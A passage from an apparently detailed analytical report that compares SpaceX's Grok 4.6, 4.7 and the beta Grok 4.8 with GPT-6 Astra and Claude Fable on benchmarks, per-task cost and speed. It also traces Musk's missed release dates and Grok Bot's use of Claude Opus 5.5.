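| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (academic questions) | 57.2% | 65.6% | 74.2% |
| Chartography (reading charts) | 71.0% | 44.8% | 73.4% |

Fable 5.2 beat both September models on every test in the table. Anthropic chose the tests, but it appears to have reported the older models' scores fairly. The two AutomationBench scores match those OpenAI had published, and GPT-6 Astra beats Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on six of the nine tests. The score a new Grok would need to match the September models depends on which model it is compared with. For example, a Grok that solved 35% of FrontierCode 2.0 would be ahead of Fable 5.1 but well behind GPT-6 Astra.

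The top score on Epoch's index rose from 169 to 174 between 24 September and 3 December. That is nearly twice the 2.7-point rise implied by Epoch's trend line, which was based on data up to 1 September. Anthropic's gain was larger. Fable 5.2 scored 8 points higher than Fable 5.1, an increase that would take about seven months at the usual rate.

Meanwhile, more models had reached the September level. Google publicly released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October, less than three weeks after Musk's post, and Mantell and Stewart gave it 166, the same score as Fable 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic's cheaper line, had reached 169. By the time Musk's window opened on 24 November, a model as good as Fable 5.1 would have been respectable but no longer remarkable.

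OpenAI's improvement from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 Astra is harder to measure. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI promises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. Hong places GPT-6.2 Astra with Fable 5.2 at the top of Epoch's index, and Artificial Analysis ranked it second on its own index. The research firm SemiAnalysis put it first on GDPx, a new benchmark of 206 tasks in 11 fields from chip design to law. But in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) also called it bad at software engineering, and called Fable 5.2 smart but expensive. Grok might therefore match GPT-6.2 Astra more easily in coding than Astra's overall rank suggests.

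Ordinary users may not notice much of this. Mowshowitz thought Fable 5.2 would not be noticeably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes and recommended it for long, difficult or complex tasks. Anthropic also suggests that customers start with Opus 5.5 for most everyday work. Mollick, who tried Fable 5.2 before its release, was more impressed. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he called it "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by which he meant an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He still found important areas where it fell well behind people.

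Grok's main advantage over Fable had been its price, but Fable became cheaper as it improved. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Fable 5.2, a fifth less than for Fable 5.1, and says the newer model produces output up to 30% faster.

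## How does Grok 4.7 compare with GPT-6 and Claude Fable?

Grok 4.7 was SpaceX's newest model when Musk made his forecast, and in early December Artificial Analysis still recommended it as the replacement for Grok 4.6. Grok 4.7 came close to Claude Fable 5.1 in office work and did better in electrical engineering, but it was far behind both Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on hard command-line tasks. SpaceX charged much less per token than OpenAI or Anthropic, but Grok used so many tokens that completing a task could cost as much as with GPT-6.

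### What was new

SpaceX built Grok 4.7 on a new base model (the product of pretraining) that was larger than the one behind Grok 4.6. The company had credited Grok 4.6's gains to later stages of training, so Grok 4.7 was probably the bigger change. SpaceX again gave no parameter count at launch.

According to SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), the reinforcement learning also ran for longer, on a harder mix of tasks with more problems that take many hours. The company reported that the model was better at checking its own work and keeping track of a long job. SpaceXAI also trained it to work inside Grok Bot, a harness that can split a job among several agents and have them check each other's output. This could give Grok an advantage in SpaceX's own products that it lacks elsewhere. Grok 4.5 had already scored lower on DeepSWE when an outside company ran every model in the same harness.

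SpaceX also replaced the safeguards that keep the model from helping with dangerous requests. It reported a leading score of 62.4% on a biosafety benchmark from LatchBio. On HackerBench, SpaceX's own test of risky cybersecurity requests, Grok 4.7 let through 3.3% of the risky prompts and, according to the company, rarely blocked legitimate work. If that holds up in practice, some security researchers may prefer Grok to Fable, which routes many of their questions to a weaker model.

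### SpaceX's own scores

SpaceX published seven test results beside those of Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1.

| Test | Grok 4.7 (xhigh) | Grok 4.6 (high) | GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 (coding) | 46.3% | 40.4% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (coding) | 71.0% (high) | 65.2% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| EEBench (electrical engineering) | 64.0% | 53.0% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
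| AA-Briefcase v1.1 (long office projects) | 1657 | 1546 | 1487 | 1678 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 38.0% | 20.3% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark (legal work) | 19.6% | 15.8% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| HealthBench Professional (clinical reasoning) | 56.7% | 48.5% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

Grok 4.7 scored higher than Fable 5.1 on three of the seven benchmarks and higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on five. Some of these leads are tiny. Grok led Sol by 0.7 points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is less than half a task out of 66, and it led Fable by one point on DeepSWE.

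Grok's wins on EEBench and Harvey's legal test are much clearer, but the legal scores are strange. Fable 5 scored 11.3% in SpaceX's August table, while Fable 5.1, a better model on most other evidence, scored 6.7% in September. Sol, which was level with Grok 4.6 on Artificial Analysis's index in August, scored only 2.5%. The grading or test setup may affect these results as much as legal ability does. Still, Grok has led by a wide margin in two successive releases, so a law firm would have good reason to try it.

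SpaceX's worst result is on Terminal-Bench, where Grok 4.7 scored 38.0% and SpaceX listed Fable 5.1 at 57.9%, a difference of about 13 of the 66 tasks. Fable's score is slightly doubtful because OpenAI had published the same figure for GPT-6 Astra, and SpaceX may have copied it from the wrong column. When Artificial Analysis ran the test itself, Fable 5.1 scored 52.0% and Astra 59.1%, both well ahead of Grok 4.7's score.

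Different effort settings make Grok 4.7's improvement over Grok 4.6 harder to judge. SpaceX ran Grok 4.7 at "xhigh", its top setting, on every test except DeepSWE, and ran Grok 4.6 at "high", although Grok 4.6 also has an xhigh setting. Some of the gain could therefore come from extra computation. That probably doesn't explain the jump on Terminal-Bench, because Artificial Analysis tested Grok 4.6 at xhigh and measured only 17.2%, less than SpaceX reported for it at high.

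Fable 5.1 beat Grok 4.7 by 5.5 points on CursorBench, which was developed by Cursor, a company SpaceX owns. SpaceX also trained Grok on records of programmers using Cursor, and the benchmark's tasks may resemble those records more than they resemble anything OpenAI or Anthropic trained on. A Grok win would therefore have needed independent confirmation, but the loss is more credible because SpaceX has no reason to make its own model look worse than it is.

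### Where SpaceX compared Grok with GPT-6

SpaceX's table lists OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol instead of GPT-6 Astra, even though customers had been using Astra for about two weeks. Charts further down the same announcement include Astra, so SpaceX did have some results for it.

One of the charts is very good for Grok. GDPval consists of tasks from the work of professionals such as lawyers, nurses and financial analysts, and its Elo scores show how models rank when graders compare their work. Fable 5.1 scored 1735, Grok 4.7 1695, Grok 4.6 1605 and GPT-6 Astra 1542. On the standard Elo scale, a model that is *d* points ahead should win a fraction

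1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

of its comparisons. Grok 4.7's lead of 153 points over Astra would mean winning about 71% of the time. Fable's lead of 40 points over Grok would mean winning about 56%, so a customer who saw only a few pieces of work from each might not notice a difference.

Astra beat Grok 4.7 on EEBench, an electrical engineering test, according to Deutscher's *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (2026). SpaceX included EEBench in its main table, where a GPT-6 column would have moved Grok from first place to second. The GDPval result, by contrast, would have favored Grok. SpaceX may have preferred to compare Grok with models closer in price, but leaving out GPT-6 also kept Astra's high coding scores out of the table.

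### Independent tests

Grok 4.6 scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index, but by the time SpaceX released Grok 4.7, Artificial Analysis had replaced that index with a harder version, 4.3. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first on the new version with 53, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 51, Fable 5 at 50, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 48 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 47. Grok 4.6 was not in the top six, so its score can be no higher than 47.

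Grok did much worse after the index changed its command-line test. Grok 4.6 scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which the older index used. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which the new index used, it scored 17.2%, while Claude Opus 5 scored 49.0%. Grok's score on the older test left little room for a stronger model to score higher, which helps explain why Grok looked closer to the leaders in August than it did a month later.

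SpaceX's figures suggest that Grok 4.7 moved closer to GPT-6 Astra but probably did not catch it. To match Astra, it needed to score at least 6 points higher on the index than Grok 4.3. Terminal-Bench 4.0 counted for 10% of the index, so a rise from about 17% to 38% on that test would add roughly 2 points. Better office work would also raise the score, but the index covered physics, scientific programming and difficult academic questions too, and SpaceX published no improvement in those areas at launch.

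Artificial Analysis has since changed its index again. According to its page for Grok 4.6, version 5.0.2 has nine tests, including harder ones for science and software engineering. Grok 4.6 scores 31, below the median of about 44 for models in its price range. GPT-6 Astra scores 57, and Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November. On the six tests in SpaceX's table that use percentages, Grok 4.7 improved on Grok 4.6 by between 4 and 18 points. Grok 4.6 trails Astra by 26 points, which is more than the largest of those gains, so Grok 4.7 would have had to improve much more on the other tests to match Astra.

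Grok 4.6 was furthest behind on Terminal-Bench-Science and GDP.pdf. It scored 2.9% on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests research tasks at the command line. Anthropic had reported more than 50% for both GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, although its setup may have differed. On GDP.pdf, which asks questions about long professional documents, 17.2% of Grok 4.6's answers included everything the graders required. In early September, Artificial Analysis listed scores of 33.2% for Astra and 26.2% for Fable 5.1.

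Grok 4.6 did well on business workflows, coming second on AutomationBench-AA with 66.7% to Astra's 68.5%, according to Artificial Analysis. The benchmark tests whether an agent can use simulated business applications to complete processes in finance, sales, support and other departments. Its 657 tasks are private, so SpaceX could not have trained the model on them. However, the score gives partial credit. When Artificial Analysis counted only workflows in which a model completed every objective without breaking a rule, it named Astra (41.6%), Fable 5.1 (32.1%) and Opus 5 (28.3%) as the leaders. This stricter measure matters more for a business that wants an agent to handle its accounts unsupervised.

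In August, Grok 4.6 also tied with Claude Opus 5 for first place on a separate index of agent tasks, with both scoring 59, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026). Artificial Analysis found Grok 4.6's office work consistently good in analysis and presentation, and placed it level with Fable 5 but behind the Opus 5 models.

Several well-known testers appear not to have scored Grok 4.7 by early December. Epoch AI's capabilities index gave Astra 169 and Fable 5.2 174, and it had listed Grok 4.3 Beta, from April, but it seems to have had no score for Grok 4.7. METR, a research group that estimates how long a task AI agents can complete, also seems to have published no result for Grok 4.7. The best available evidence on learning new games and on users' votes is about Grok 4.6.

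Grok 4.6 scored only 2.11% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a model learns unfamiliar games. The ARC Prize Foundation verified the score, and the run cost $5,612 in total. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 both scored at least 70% on the standard setup in November. Grok 4.6 did much better on the older ARC-AGI-2, which uses visual puzzles, scoring 67.1% at $0.76 a puzzle. Grok 4.7 may have improved on both tests, but from a very low starting score on ARC-AGI-3.

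On Arena, where people choose between answers from two unnamed models, Grok 4.6 ranked fourth for web development but 42nd for text, according to ApX, a site that collects model rankings. Grok's writing style may be part of the reason. On Artificial Analysis's personality tests, it ranked above 78% of models for transparency, which covers truthfulness and admitting uncertainty, but near the bottom for organization and in about the lowest quarter for warmth. People comparing two chat answers may prefer a friendlier or better organized one even if Grok's is correct, while programmers judging a finished web page don't have to read much of Grok's prose.

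### What reviewers found

The software engineer Addy Osmani liked Grok 4.5 for fast, cheap work in which a mistake would do little harm. Some of its coding impressed him, and he collected examples from other programmers. Matt Holt, who wrote the Caddy web server, used Grok to build an iPhone app with Apple's graphics tools. Gene Kim, an author on software development, got noticeably better output on an advanced engineering task, but the model also made up some Python errors. Osmani wanted more from SpaceX on safety and trust before relying on Grok for serious work.

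Opinions of Grok 4.6 depended partly on how much weight reviewers gave to the composite score. In *SpaceX is quietly assembling the whole AI stack*, Banks (2026) treats the score of 61 as evidence of an extraordinary recovery. The last of Musk's eleven co-founders at xAI had left in March, and Banks argued that the model itself could not explain how xAI had caught up with OpenAI by August, crediting instead the chips, data centers and other assets that SpaceX owned.

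Forkast was more critical of the same score, arguing that a composite can hide weak results in pure coding. Its review also objected that SpaceX had released two models in a row without a model card, which describes how a developer tested a model and the model's known limits. The omission matters most to companies that let an agent act without supervision, since they need to know how it fails before they give it access to anything important.

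Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026) recommended budgeting for the model by task rather than by token price, which had not changed. GitHub had turned the model on by default for most organizations that use its Copilot coding assistant, so many programmers could try it without signing up separately. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, administrators had to enable Grok themselves.

### Was the gap closing?

The cleanest check is to compare each Grok model, as of its release day, with a leading rival on the same test. Three tests allow at least two such comparisons. The scores come from several testers and companies, so differences of a point or two mean little.

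| Test | Grok model | Grok's score | Leading rival's score | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Grok 4.5, July | 54 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | 6 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Grok 4.6, August | 61 | Claude Opus 5: 63 | 2 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Grok 4.5, July | 54% | Claude Fable 5: 70% | 16 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Grok 4.6, August | 65.9% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 73% | 7 |
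| DeepSWE 1.1 | Grok 4.7, September | 71.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 74.1% | 3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Grok 4.6, August | 17.2% | Claude Opus 5: 49.0% | 32 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Grok 4.7, September | 38.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 59.1% | 21 |

Grok got closer on all three. Artificial Analysis adjusted its index between July and August, but this makes little difference to the result. In July, it scored Grok 4.5 at 54, Fable 5 at 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. By August each score was two points higher, so the gaps between Grok 4.5 and the other two had not changed. Grok 4.6 itself narrowed the gap to two points.

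The DeepSWE results are the best evidence that SpaceX was catching up in programming, and they include GPT-6. SpaceX progressed just as fast on Terminal-Bench, but started much further behind. Both comparisons rely on SpaceX's own figures for Grok 4.7, and OpenAI supplied Astra's DeepSWE score.

SpaceX appears to have been between one and three months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on the work. Sol was in Artificial Analysis's July rankings. Grok 4.6 matched its overall score about a month later, and Grok 4.7 matched Sol on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in late September, about ten weeks after those rankings. That is a small lag for a company whose coding models were mediocre in the spring.

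But comparing models on Grok's release dates makes SpaceX look better, because each new Grok narrows the gap, which widens again when a rival releases a better model. Grok 4.6 was two points behind the best public model in August. A few weeks later, by OpenAI's figure for Fable 5.1, it was nearly five points behind. After Grok 4.7 came out, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra raised the standard again in November, while SpaceX's newest generally available model stayed the same.

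A shrinking gap isn't enough to support Musk's argument about acceleration. Grok's DeepSWE score rose about 12 points between July and August and about 5 between August and September, with similar intervals between the releases. This looks like a slowdown, but gains usually get harder to make near the top of a test, and three scores on one coding benchmark aren't enough to establish whether Grok's progress is speeding up or slowing down.

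### Price and speed

SpaceX kept the price at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, even though the new base model was larger and presumably more expensive to run. For a short job, this is much cheaper than GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, at $10 and $50.

The price difference between Grok and Astra is smaller for long agent jobs. At each step, the model rereads the job's history, including the files it has opened and the results of its commands, and these repeated tokens soon outnumber the ones it writes. Companies store the processed history and charge less for reusing it, as "cached input". SpaceX takes 75% off its input price and OpenAI takes off 90%, so reused input costs $0.50 per million tokens with Grok and $1 with Astra, a much smaller difference than in their output prices.

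Grok also uses more tokens. To complete the current Artificial Analysis index, Grok 4.6 at xhigh used 4.55 billion input tokens and 79.9 million output tokens, while GPT-6 Astra at max used 1.68 billion and 54.3 million. If every input token had qualified for the cached price, input would have cost about $2,275 for Grok and $1,680 for Astra, and output about $480 for Grok and $2,715 for Astra. Grok would still have been cheaper overall, at about $2,750 compared with $4,400, but the gap is much smaller than the gap in listed prices. Artificial Analysis's measured costs, weighted across the tests, were $4.68 per task for Grok 4.6 and $6.24 for Astra.

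Digital Matters, citing Artificial Analysis, reported that Grok 4.7 wrote about twice as many output tokens as Grok 4.6 on the same work. At their default settings, Grok 4.7 cost about $2.73 per task, 47% more than Grok 4.6 at $1.86. At its top setting, Grok 4.7 cost $3.74. Developers also pay double for the entire request if the prompt is longer than 200,000 tokens, which can easily happen when an agent works on a large program.

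By September, the best GPT-6 and Grok settings cost about the same per task. Artificial Analysis measured $3.26 for Astra at max and $3.74 for Grok 4.7, though on slightly different versions of its index (4.3 and 4.3.2). Fable 5.1 cost $7.63, about twice as much as Grok. In July, Grok 4.5 had cost $0.31 per task, less than a third of Sol's $1.04 and about a ninth of Fable 5's $2.75. SpaceX had lost most of its cost advantage over OpenAI in ten weeks, partly by training Grok to work for longer on harder problems.

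Comparing the models at lower effort settings doesn't clearly make Grok 4.7 more competitive. In September, before Grok 4.7 appeared, Artificial Analysis found that each of Astra's five settings had the lowest cost per task for its level of intelligence, and that no Grok model was among the best-value choices. At $3.74 per task, Grok 4.7 could have joined them only by scoring above 53, which Astra already scored for $3.26.

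SpaceX had a better case in coding. Deutscher reported that Grok 4.7 cost an average of $4.69 per task on CursorBench 4.0, less than Sol or Fable 5.1. SpaceX ran both rivals at expensive settings that favor quality, and they might have solved nearly as many tasks at a cheaper setting. Still, a programmer whose work resembles that test could reasonably accept a score 5.5 points below Fable's to save money.

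Grok's speed is a more dependable advantage. Artificial Analysis measured Grok 4.6 at roughly 70 to 78 output tokens a second and Astra at 39. At the top setting, Grok began its answer after about 25 seconds, while Astra took almost four and a half minutes. An average index task took Grok 12 to 14 minutes and Astra 22. SpaceX serves Grok 4.7 at the same speed as Grok 4.6, but a model that writes twice as many tokens will take longer to finish. SpaceX also sells a version of Grok 4.7 that writes twice as fast for twice the price, but only in Cursor and Grok Build. It may be worth the price to a programmer who waits for each answer before making the next change.

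## What has SpaceX released since the prediction?

Between 24 September and 6 December 2026, SpaceX released no new general-purpose model, meaning one for writing, coding and office work. Grok 4.8 was in beta, and Grok 4.7 remained the newest Grok on sale. SpaceX released a new voice model and several additions to its products. Musk announced that Grok Bot, the company's agent app, would use a rival's model, Claude Opus 5.5, for some of its work.

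SpaceX released Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 within 75 days, from 8 July to 21 September. It then went at least 76 days without releasing a successor, although Musk had planned in June to release a brand-new model every month.

Most of the dates below come from the company's announcements and SpaceXSI's *Release Notes* for developers. The November entries are based on press reports and a consultancy's blog.

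| Date in 2026 | Event | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 28 September | Team Bots, which colleagues can share | Product feature |
| 7 October | Musk says Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5 and other outside models | Product change |
| 12 October | X Subscription | Bundle of existing products |
| 14 October | Grok Voice 3.0 | New specialized model |
| 27 October | Custom moderation controls | Developer feature |
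| Mid-November | Planned start of limited access to Grok 4.8 | Beta of a general model |
| By 29 November | Grok Bot 1.3.0 | Product update |

### Grok 4.8 in training

Musk was already describing Grok 4.8 a week before Grok 4.7 went on sale. IT之家's *马斯克：Grok 4.8模型本周完成训练，参数量2.5万亿* (2026) reports that the model would have 2.5 trillion parameters and that SpaceX was training it with new software written in C++. Musk said on 14 September that training would finish that week and reinforcement learning would then begin. If Grok 4.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters, as seems likely, Grok 4.8 is about two-thirds larger. SpaceX gave no size for Grok 4.7 at launch, so the increase over that model is unknown.

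On 10 November, Musk said that Grok 4.8 had moved from pretraining to reinforcement learning, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout*. Pretraining therefore ended between mid-September and 10 November. It may well have ended on schedule, since Musk partly blamed the delay on work that affects later stages, including a rewrite of the reinforcement learning software.

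Musk called Grok 4.8 a major departure from Grok 4.7 but said its current state did not impress him. He also said its evaluation scores were rising, without giving any. Scores on tasks like those in training should rise in any reinforcement learning run that is working. Musk's remark suggests nothing had gone badly wrong, but it does not show how Grok 4.8 compared with GPT-6 or Fable.

Musk may not have had Grok 4.8 in mind when he made his forecast. Ten days earlier, he had written that Grok 4.7 was roughly equal to Claude Opus 5 and that Grok 4.8 would be a clear improvement. He thought Grok 4.9 might be in the same class as OpenAI's Astra or Anthropic's Fable, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026).

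The dates fit that reading. Grok 4.6 came 35 days after Grok 4.5, and Grok 4.7 came 40 days after Grok 4.6. At the same pace, Grok 4.8 would have arrived in the last week of October and Grok 4.9 between 30 November and 10 December, in time for Musk's forecast.

Musk did not set out this calculation, and he may have had another plan. But if he was counting on Grok 4.9, the schedule had already slipped because Grok 4.8 was late. As of 6 December, for the prediction to come true, SpaceX had to finish Grok 4.8 and release a second model within 18 days, or Grok 4.8 had to turn out better than Musk had expected in September.

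### The Grok 4.8 beta

On 10 November Musk said that some Grok Bot users would get limited access to Grok 4.8 later that week, so the planned start was no later than about 15 November. Schock (2026), in *Grok 4.8*, adds that in mid-November Musk described a soft rollout to some Bot users, followed by one to two weeks of refinement. Schock's article is AI-assisted and relies mostly on one report by TestingCatalog, a site that follows unreleased AI products. The article gives no exact start date and does not explain how SpaceX chose the testers.

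Two weeks of refinement would have ended around 29 November. On that day, Big Hat Group's *xAI Weekly* (2026) still described Grok 4.8 as in beta, with no public model ID, price, benchmark result or release date. Outside developers can't build on Grok 4.8 without a model ID, which is the name their programs would use to request it.

Big Hat Group, a consultancy, isn't a very careful source. The same post presents a price cut of up to 50% on Grok's agent tools as recent news, but SpaceXSI announced it in November 2025. Later reports do agree with the post about Grok 4.8, though. Schock found no official date or price on 6 December. *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), published by the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元 early on 7 December Beijing time, reports that several versions of Grok 4.8 were still in beta.

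SpaceX took Grok 4.5 from beta testing inside SpaceX and Tesla to public release in ten days. The Grok 4.8 beta, if it began on time, had lasted about three weeks by 6 December. SpaceX was also giving users Grok 4.8 soon after reinforcement learning had started, so the early testers probably had a much less finished model than the Grok 4.5 testers did.

A release was then rumored for 9 December. A teaser image on X showed a "9", which the person who posted it took to be the date. Schock found no independent support for that reading. The 9 could mean something else, and Musk had already missed his previous timetable for this model. A release on 9 December would still leave 15 days before the forecast expires, enough time for outside companies to run most of the standard benchmarks.

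By 6 December, neither SpaceX nor any independent tester had published reliable scores for Grok 4.8. Musk said the company was not optimizing the model for benchmarks. That could be a good decision, but it also gives him an explanation in advance if the scores are poor. He offered no other way for customers to judge the model.

Individual testers' impressions won't be very informative either. Several versions share the name Grok 4.8, and SpaceX hasn't made clear which it will release. Testers may also have trouble telling which model Grok Bot is using. Cursor's help pages say that Grok Bot does not show the underlying model, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Grok Bot and Claude* (2026), a machine-written audit of documents and press coverage. Someone who praises Grok 4.8 for a clever answer could be praising Claude. SpaceX's security page says that usage analytics record which model served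 each request, so a company testing Grok Bot may be able to check.

Schock also reports that in early October, Musk said most requests to Grok Bot were simple and were handled by an especially fast variant of Grok 4.8. This is hard to reconcile with Musk's statement a month later that the model had only just entered reinforcement learning. He may have been describing a plan in October, or SpaceX may have finished a small variant first. Either way, a fast model for simple requests would be weak evidence about whether the full Grok 4.8 can match GPT-6 on difficult ones.

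### "Not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5

On 10 November, an X user asked Musk how Grok 4.8 compared with Claude Opus 5.5. Musk replied, "Not as good," and called Opus 5.5 a masterpiece. He thought Grok 5 should surpass it, perhaps in another two or three months, according to 新智元.

This is better evidence than most of what Musk says about Grok. He usually has a commercial reason to make it sound strong, but here he said the opposite about a model his company was about to release to customers. He had presumably also seen internal scores that nobody outside SpaceX had seen.

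The concession doesn't rule out success. Although Opus 5.5 belongs to Anthropic's cheaper line, it scored 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, level with GPT-6 Astra and three points above Claude Fable 5.1. A Grok model two or three points below Opus 5.5 would therefore be about as capable as Fable 5.1, the best Fable on sale when Musk made his forecast, and that would be enough to meet the forecast. Matching GPT-6 Astra looks less likely, because that would also mean roughly matching Opus 5.5 on the index.

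Musk considered Grok 4.7 about equal to Opus 5, and he expected Grok 4.8 to be clearly better than Grok 4.7 but not as good as Opus 5.5. In September, Opus 5 was only two points behind GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, so a model slightly better than Opus 5 could have matched both.

But Musk probably overrated Grok 4.7, which was about 11 points behind Opus 5 on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0. IT之家 reports that Musk also said Grok 4.7's handling of images and other media still needed fixing. If Grok 4.7 was somewhat below Opus 5, Grok 4.8 had to improve more than his comparison suggests.

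Grok 4.8 could also have improved after 10 November, since reinforcement learning had only recently begun. But Musk's answer suggests that he didn't expect this to be enough, because he pointed the user to Grok 5 rather than the finished Grok 4.8. Two to three months from his reply is 10 January to 10 February 2027, so he expected to pass Anthropic's cheaper line of models only after the date by which he had hoped to match its best line.

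Anthropic may release a newer model before then. 新智元 reports that work samples thought to be from Opus 5.6 were circulating online in early December, although nobody had confirmed which model produced them.

### Claude inside Grok Bot

On 7 October, a month before his reply, Musk wrote that SpaceX would pick whichever model suited each job best, including outside models such as Claude Opus 5.5, the image generator Midjourney and the music generator Suno. Constantin (2026), in *Grok Bot will use Claude Opus 5.5, Midjourney and Suno, says Musk*, explains that the change applied to Grok Bot, which had until then run only on SpaceX's own models.

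SpaceX launched Grok Bot on 11 August as a set of agents that work for long periods without supervision. Each Bot has its own cloud computer and can work on several tasks in parallel. Misunderstandings can do more harm here than in a chatbot, because an agent may spend an hour on the wrong job or send an email that its owner never wanted. SpaceX therefore has good reason to give the harder jobs to the most reliable model available, which makes Grok Bot a good place to look for a difference between models.

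Reports differed on whether Claude was already in use. Musk wrote that SpaceX "will use" it. On the same day, *Grok Bot just got a lot smarter thanks to Anthropic's Claude* (Hall, 2026) treated the change as complete. The Stochastic Parrot compared 13 headlines with Musk's post and the company's documents, and judged that seven were accurate, five stretched the facts and one had no support. A Cursor help page described Claude as already in use, but the page has no date, and the product's changelog did not mention the use of Claude.

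The best evidence that the change had begun comes from SpaceX staff. 新智元's *马斯克放大招* (2026) reports that Lauren, a member of the Grok Bot team, confirmed that the Bots themselves would run on Opus 5.5 and that the rollout had started in batches. A SpaceX product lead said that her team had been using Opus 5.5 internally for some time and that the results were amazing. Some users probably had Claude in Grok Bot by 9 October, when the article appeared, though the company gave no official start date.

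Lauren describes a larger role for Claude than Musk does in his post. A Bot running on Anthropic's Opus 5.5 would take the user's request and coordinate the job, and it could hand parts of the job to other agents. Those agents could use any model that Cursor supports, including Grok.

In a follow-up post, Musk described a simpler rule that separated simple questions from complex ones, without naming the companies whose models would answer them. 新智元 wrote that difficult programming and long, complicated documents go to Opus 5.5. That is a plausible guess given what each model is good at, but Musk never said which tasks would go to which outside model, and SpaceX had not published a list.

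Using Claude is expensive for SpaceX. Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, compared with $2 and $6 for Grok 4.7. A job with a million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens would cost $6 with Opus 5.5 and $2.60 with Grok 4.7, before any discounts for reused input. The difference for SpaceX is probably larger, since it can run its own model for less than it charges customers. 新智元 quotes a user who pointed out that the more people used Opus 5.5 in Grok Bot, the more Musk would have to subsidize them.

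SpaceX was willing to pay that premium two weeks after Musk's forecast, which is strong evidence that it considered Opus 5.5 better than its own models for at least some important tasks. If Grok had been equally good at hard tasks, SpaceX would not have needed to replace it on them. SpaceX may also have had commercial reasons for using another company's model. Cursor already supported models from several companies, so choosing among suppliers was normal for part of the business. Grok Bot also had to compete with other personal agents, including Meta's Muse, which reportedly had more than 3 million weekly users. Customers choosing among agents care more about results than about who trained the model.

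Grok Bot's success also can't be counted towards Musk's forecast, because he predicted that SpaceX would *have* a model at the level of Fable or GPT-6, not rent one from Anthropic. For the same reason, reviews of Grok Bot after early October are poor evidence about Grok unless the reviewer checked which model it was using.

### Voice, subscriptions and coding tools

Grok Voice 3.0, released on 14 October, was the only new model among SpaceX's main announcements after the forecast. It answers speech with speech, for uses such as telephone agents. SpaceXSI's *Grok Voice 3.0* (2026) calls it the world's most intelligent voice model. It replaced Grok Voice 2.0 after 11 weeks and costs the same. Developers who had asked for the latest voice model got the new one automatically.

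Even if the company's claim is correct, it doesn't show that Grok Voice 3.0 is at the level of GPT-6 or Fable. The tests on which those models lead consist largely of programming, research and long office projects, most of which a telephone agent doesn't need to do. Grok Voice 3.0 does show that SpaceX could still finish and release a model that autumn while Grok 4.8 was late.

The other announcements mainly changed how customers buy and use existing models. Team Bots, introduced on 28 September, let an organization give a Bot its files, apps and expertise and share it with colleagues, who can use it in the app or in Slack. The X Subscription, introduced on 12 October, combined Grok, Grok Bot, Cursor and X Premium in one plan. On 27 October, developers gained settings for how Grok handles sexual content, violence and profanity, according to SpaceXSI. These settings may reassure companies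 that remember Grok's earlier scandals, but they don't make the model more capable.

Grok Bot passed version 1.0 during the same period. The newest version in its changelog was 0.68.1 around 10 October, and Big Hat Group put it at 1.3.0 by 29 November. Version 1.3.0 let agents hand work to one another in Slack, connected to the recruiting service Ashby, and handled blind copies in draft emails. SpaceX could add these useful office features without improving the underlying model. Companies usually call a product 1.0 when they consider it ready for wider use, though customers may still be wary. Constantin mentions an early user of such agents who kept using Grok Bot but had not connected it to his email.

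SpaceX's coding products changed too, mostly in name. Big Hat Group reports that developers lost access on 19 November to grok-build-0.1, a coding model that SpaceX had introduced in May and that is separate from its coding tool, Grok Build. Around 1 December, SpaceX reportedly also gave the name Grok Build to Cursor, which the X Subscription had still listed under its old name in October. The renamed product would have offered no new general Grok model except to users with access to the Grok 4.8 beta.

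## Why have Grok 4.8 and Grok 5 taken longer than planned?

Musk mainly blames the delay to Grok 4.8 on SpaceX's rewrite of the software it uses to train and run its models. That is believable, but the rewrite had begun before he set most of the dates that SpaceX missed, so he also underestimated how long it would take. A shortage of computing power probably did little to delay Grok 4.8, because SpaceX was renting out a large share of its chips to competitors. A shortage may matter more for Grok 5, which could be several times larger.

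### Musk's dates

On 28 June 2026 Musk said SpaceX would release models "completely trained from scratch" every month for the rest of the year, according to IANS's *Grok 4.5 enters private testing at SpaceX, Tesla* (2026). That would have meant six models from July to December. SpaceX released three by the end of September and none in October or November.

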